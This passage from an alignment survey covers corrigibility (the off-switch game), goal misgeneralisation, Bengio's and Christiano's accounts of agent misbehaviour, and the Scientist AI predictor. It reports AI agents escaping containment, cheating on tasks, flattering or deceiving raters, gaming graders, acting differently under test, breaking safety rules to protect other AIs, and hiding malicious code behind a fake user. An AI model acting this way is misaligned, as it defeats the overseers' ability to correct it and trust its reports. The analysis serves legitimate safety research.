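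An objective written as a readable sentence can still leave the important decision open. For example, "Deliver parcels without getting in people's way" doesn't specify how many blocked corridors are as bad as one lost parcel. The language model has to decide that using its opaque weights, which the proposal was meant to avoid relying on. Wen acknowledges a related worry about other methods, that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with its behaviour. He responds that each instrumental goal must appear as an extension of the agent's stated preferences and that people can audit the agent's record, but these safeguards would catch a careless agent more reliably than a deceptive one.

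Wen also has the language model calculate expected free energy in two ways and keep revising until the results agree. The two formulas are always equal, as they were for the parcel robot, so comparing the results can reveal an error in the reasoning but not a mistake in $C$.

Wen reports no experiments and calls the work conceptual. He proposes tests on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, to measure how agents respond to feedback during a task and how far their preferences drift. He also claims that minimising surprise makes agents responsive to correction. That may be true of corrections to beliefs. But if someone wants to change the parcel robot's $C$ so that it prefers lockers to desks, the resulting locker deliveries are failures under the robot's current $C$.

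### When an agent accepts correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the off-switch game in 2016 to examine when an agent would have a reason to allow this. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ and makes no mistakes allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so the robot's incentive to wait is

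$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative. Suppose the recipient's desk is covered in papers. Leaving the parcel on top has a value of 1 if the recipient doesn't mind and −2 if the papers matter, and the robot estimates a 70% chance that the recipient doesn't mind. Acting at once is worth $0.7 - 0.6$, or 0.1, and waiting is worth 0.7. The robot waits because it is unsure whether the papers matter and the recipient knows.

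The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\epsilon$, waiting is worth $0.7 - 1.3\epsilon$, so the robot waits as long as the person errs less than 46% of the time. Once the robot is 99% sure that the recipient doesn't mind, it waits only if the person errs less than 2% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never errs, and loses something if waiting takes time.

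Preference learning therefore gives an agent a reason to accept correction only while it has something left to learn from the person. Losing that reason is appropriate if the agent has learned the right objective. But if its candidate rewards don't include the right one, or it overestimates $\kappa$, it may become confident in the wrong objective and stop deferring when correction matters most. Assuming that people make more mistakes can keep the agent from becoming overconfident, but it also gives the agent a reason to disregard their decisions.

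A robot with a fixed reward or a fixed prior $C$ has no uncertainty about its objective. The information gain in expected free energy doesn't change this, because it normally concerns the state of the world. A designer could make the recipient's wishes part of the hidden state, and the robot would then have a reason to ask about them. As in preference learning, that reason would disappear once the robot was sure what they were.

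Another approach is to reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from task performance and gives safety priority, so that no number of deliveries could justify ignoring an order to stop. It proves that this priority can hold despite approximation errors, and that no general procedure can determine whether any given agent is still safe after someone has hacked it, although such checks are feasible over a limited number of steps. The agent no longer has to be uncertain, but the designer has to define "an order to stop" well enough that the agent can't satisfy the definition in an unwanted way.

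### What an agent learns to pursue

The arguments about tampering and deference assume that an agent pursues the objective in its specification. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say they address only outer alignment, which concerns the objective used in training. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective.

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we shouldn't expect a system trained by reinforcement learning to pursue reward as its goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward in the past. If a robot never rewired a scanner during training, it was never rewarded for doing so, and it may have learned a goal involving parcels or corridors, or no clear goal at all. Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they are defined to maximise reward. If Turner is right, Ring and Orseau's argument applies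 less to trained neural networks.

Turner's point also means that a correct reward doesn't guarantee a correct goal. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The parcel robot could make the same mistake if the desk stood beside a window throughout training and someone then moved the desk.

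A preference prior avoids this problem if the software calculates expected free energy from $C$ each time it makes a decision. The agent then uses the objective directly and doesn't have to acquire it through training. The same is true of a planner that looks up a written reward. The protection disappears in several common designs:

- If a neural network learns the states, the one labelled "delivered" may really represent being near the window.
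- If a network learns to choose actions that minimise expected free energy, as when Shin and colleagues used its negative as a reward, it can misgeneralise like any other trained policy.
- If the agent learns $C$ from experience, it may acquire a different objective altogether, like the agents of Sajid, Ball and colleagues that came to prefer holes.

Wen's agents would have their preferences written in the prompt, but whether the agents acted on those preferences would depend on how the developer had trained the language model. Inner alignment therefore depends on how much of the decision a trained network makes.

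### Explanations of recent misbehaviour

In a series of incidents, AI agents escaped containment, cheated on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces this behaviour to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns that carry those goals, including self-preservation. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for correct answers, completed tasks and the approval of raters. A model can win approval by flattering or deceiving raters, so approval is a poor measure of whether it has behaved well.

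Bengio agrees with Turner that developers use rewards only to adjust the network, but argues that a trained system behaves as if rewards were still coming. On this view, developers can predict how a more capable agent will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. The cheating that METR and AISI observed in finished models fits this view, but it also fits Turner's, because a habit of cheating could outlast the reward that produced it. If Bengio is right, a capable agent should also find and use forms of tampering that it never practised, which it might not do if Turner is right.

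Bengio presents his account as a set of hypotheses. Together, its two causes can explain almost any misbehaviour, so the account is hard to refute without experiments that vary one cause at a time. Some incidents seem to fit one cause better than the other. For example, models sometimes break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this doesn't help with any task a user has set. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain this behaviour. If so, a KL penalty would also preserve some of the behaviour that developers want to remove.

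Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human comparisons, gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton described the method as a temporary fix, because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by AISI. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade them that its request was reasonable.

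Christiano said there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That estimate is an expert's judgement. One incident can't establish which part of training caused the behaviour. His point about grading is easier to assess, and it also applies to preference priors learned only from successful attempts, because something has to grade the attempts.

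Better grading may be only a temporary solution. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said in Toronto that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, whichever kind of objective the designer chose.

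### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposed remedy is a system that predicts but has no objective for the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design, which he calls Scientist AI, and argued that it should use Bayesian methods to weigh competing explanations so that it doesn't become overconfident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety.

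The design starts by rewriting the training data. If a colleague's email says that a parcel has arrived, the rewritten data states only that the colleague wrote this. The predictor assigns a probability to the separate statement that the parcel has arrived. This should teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Developers then train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it answers. Ordinary software uses the predictor's answers to make decisions. For each proposed action, the software first checks the predictor's estimate of the probability of harm, and blocks the action if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

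Such a predictor differs from Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which chooses actions that make its predictions come true and therefore uses the delusion box. It also differs from an active inference agent because it has a prior in the ordinary sense but no $C$. Making the world more predictable would not improve its score, because the data it must explain is already fixed.

Training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to cause a serious disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors do this. They group predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove that

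$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. (This $C$ is not a preference prior.) If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share by at most a factor of 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The theorem is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, partly because nothing in training rewards causing harm, but they acknowledge that a feature training does favour could happen to be correlated with danger.

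A predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design requires it to support its answers with explicit statements and estimate the probability of each one, so a false explanation should conflict with its other answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this requirement doesn't cover information that the predictor can't express in words.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If the system forecasts that route 1 will be crowded, people may avoid it and make the forecast false. If it forecasts that everyone will use route 1, people may follow the forecast and make it true. When several forecasts would each come true, the surrounding software chooses between them using criteria that people can audit. Those criteria amount to preferences about what should happen, so the design moves part of the objective from the predictor into the surrounding software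 without eliminating it.

The most practical objection is that people want AI that acts. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. The formal paper sets requirements for the step that rewrites the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The paper also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. If developers use the predictor to control a parcel robot, they still have to specify which outcomes the robot should pursue.
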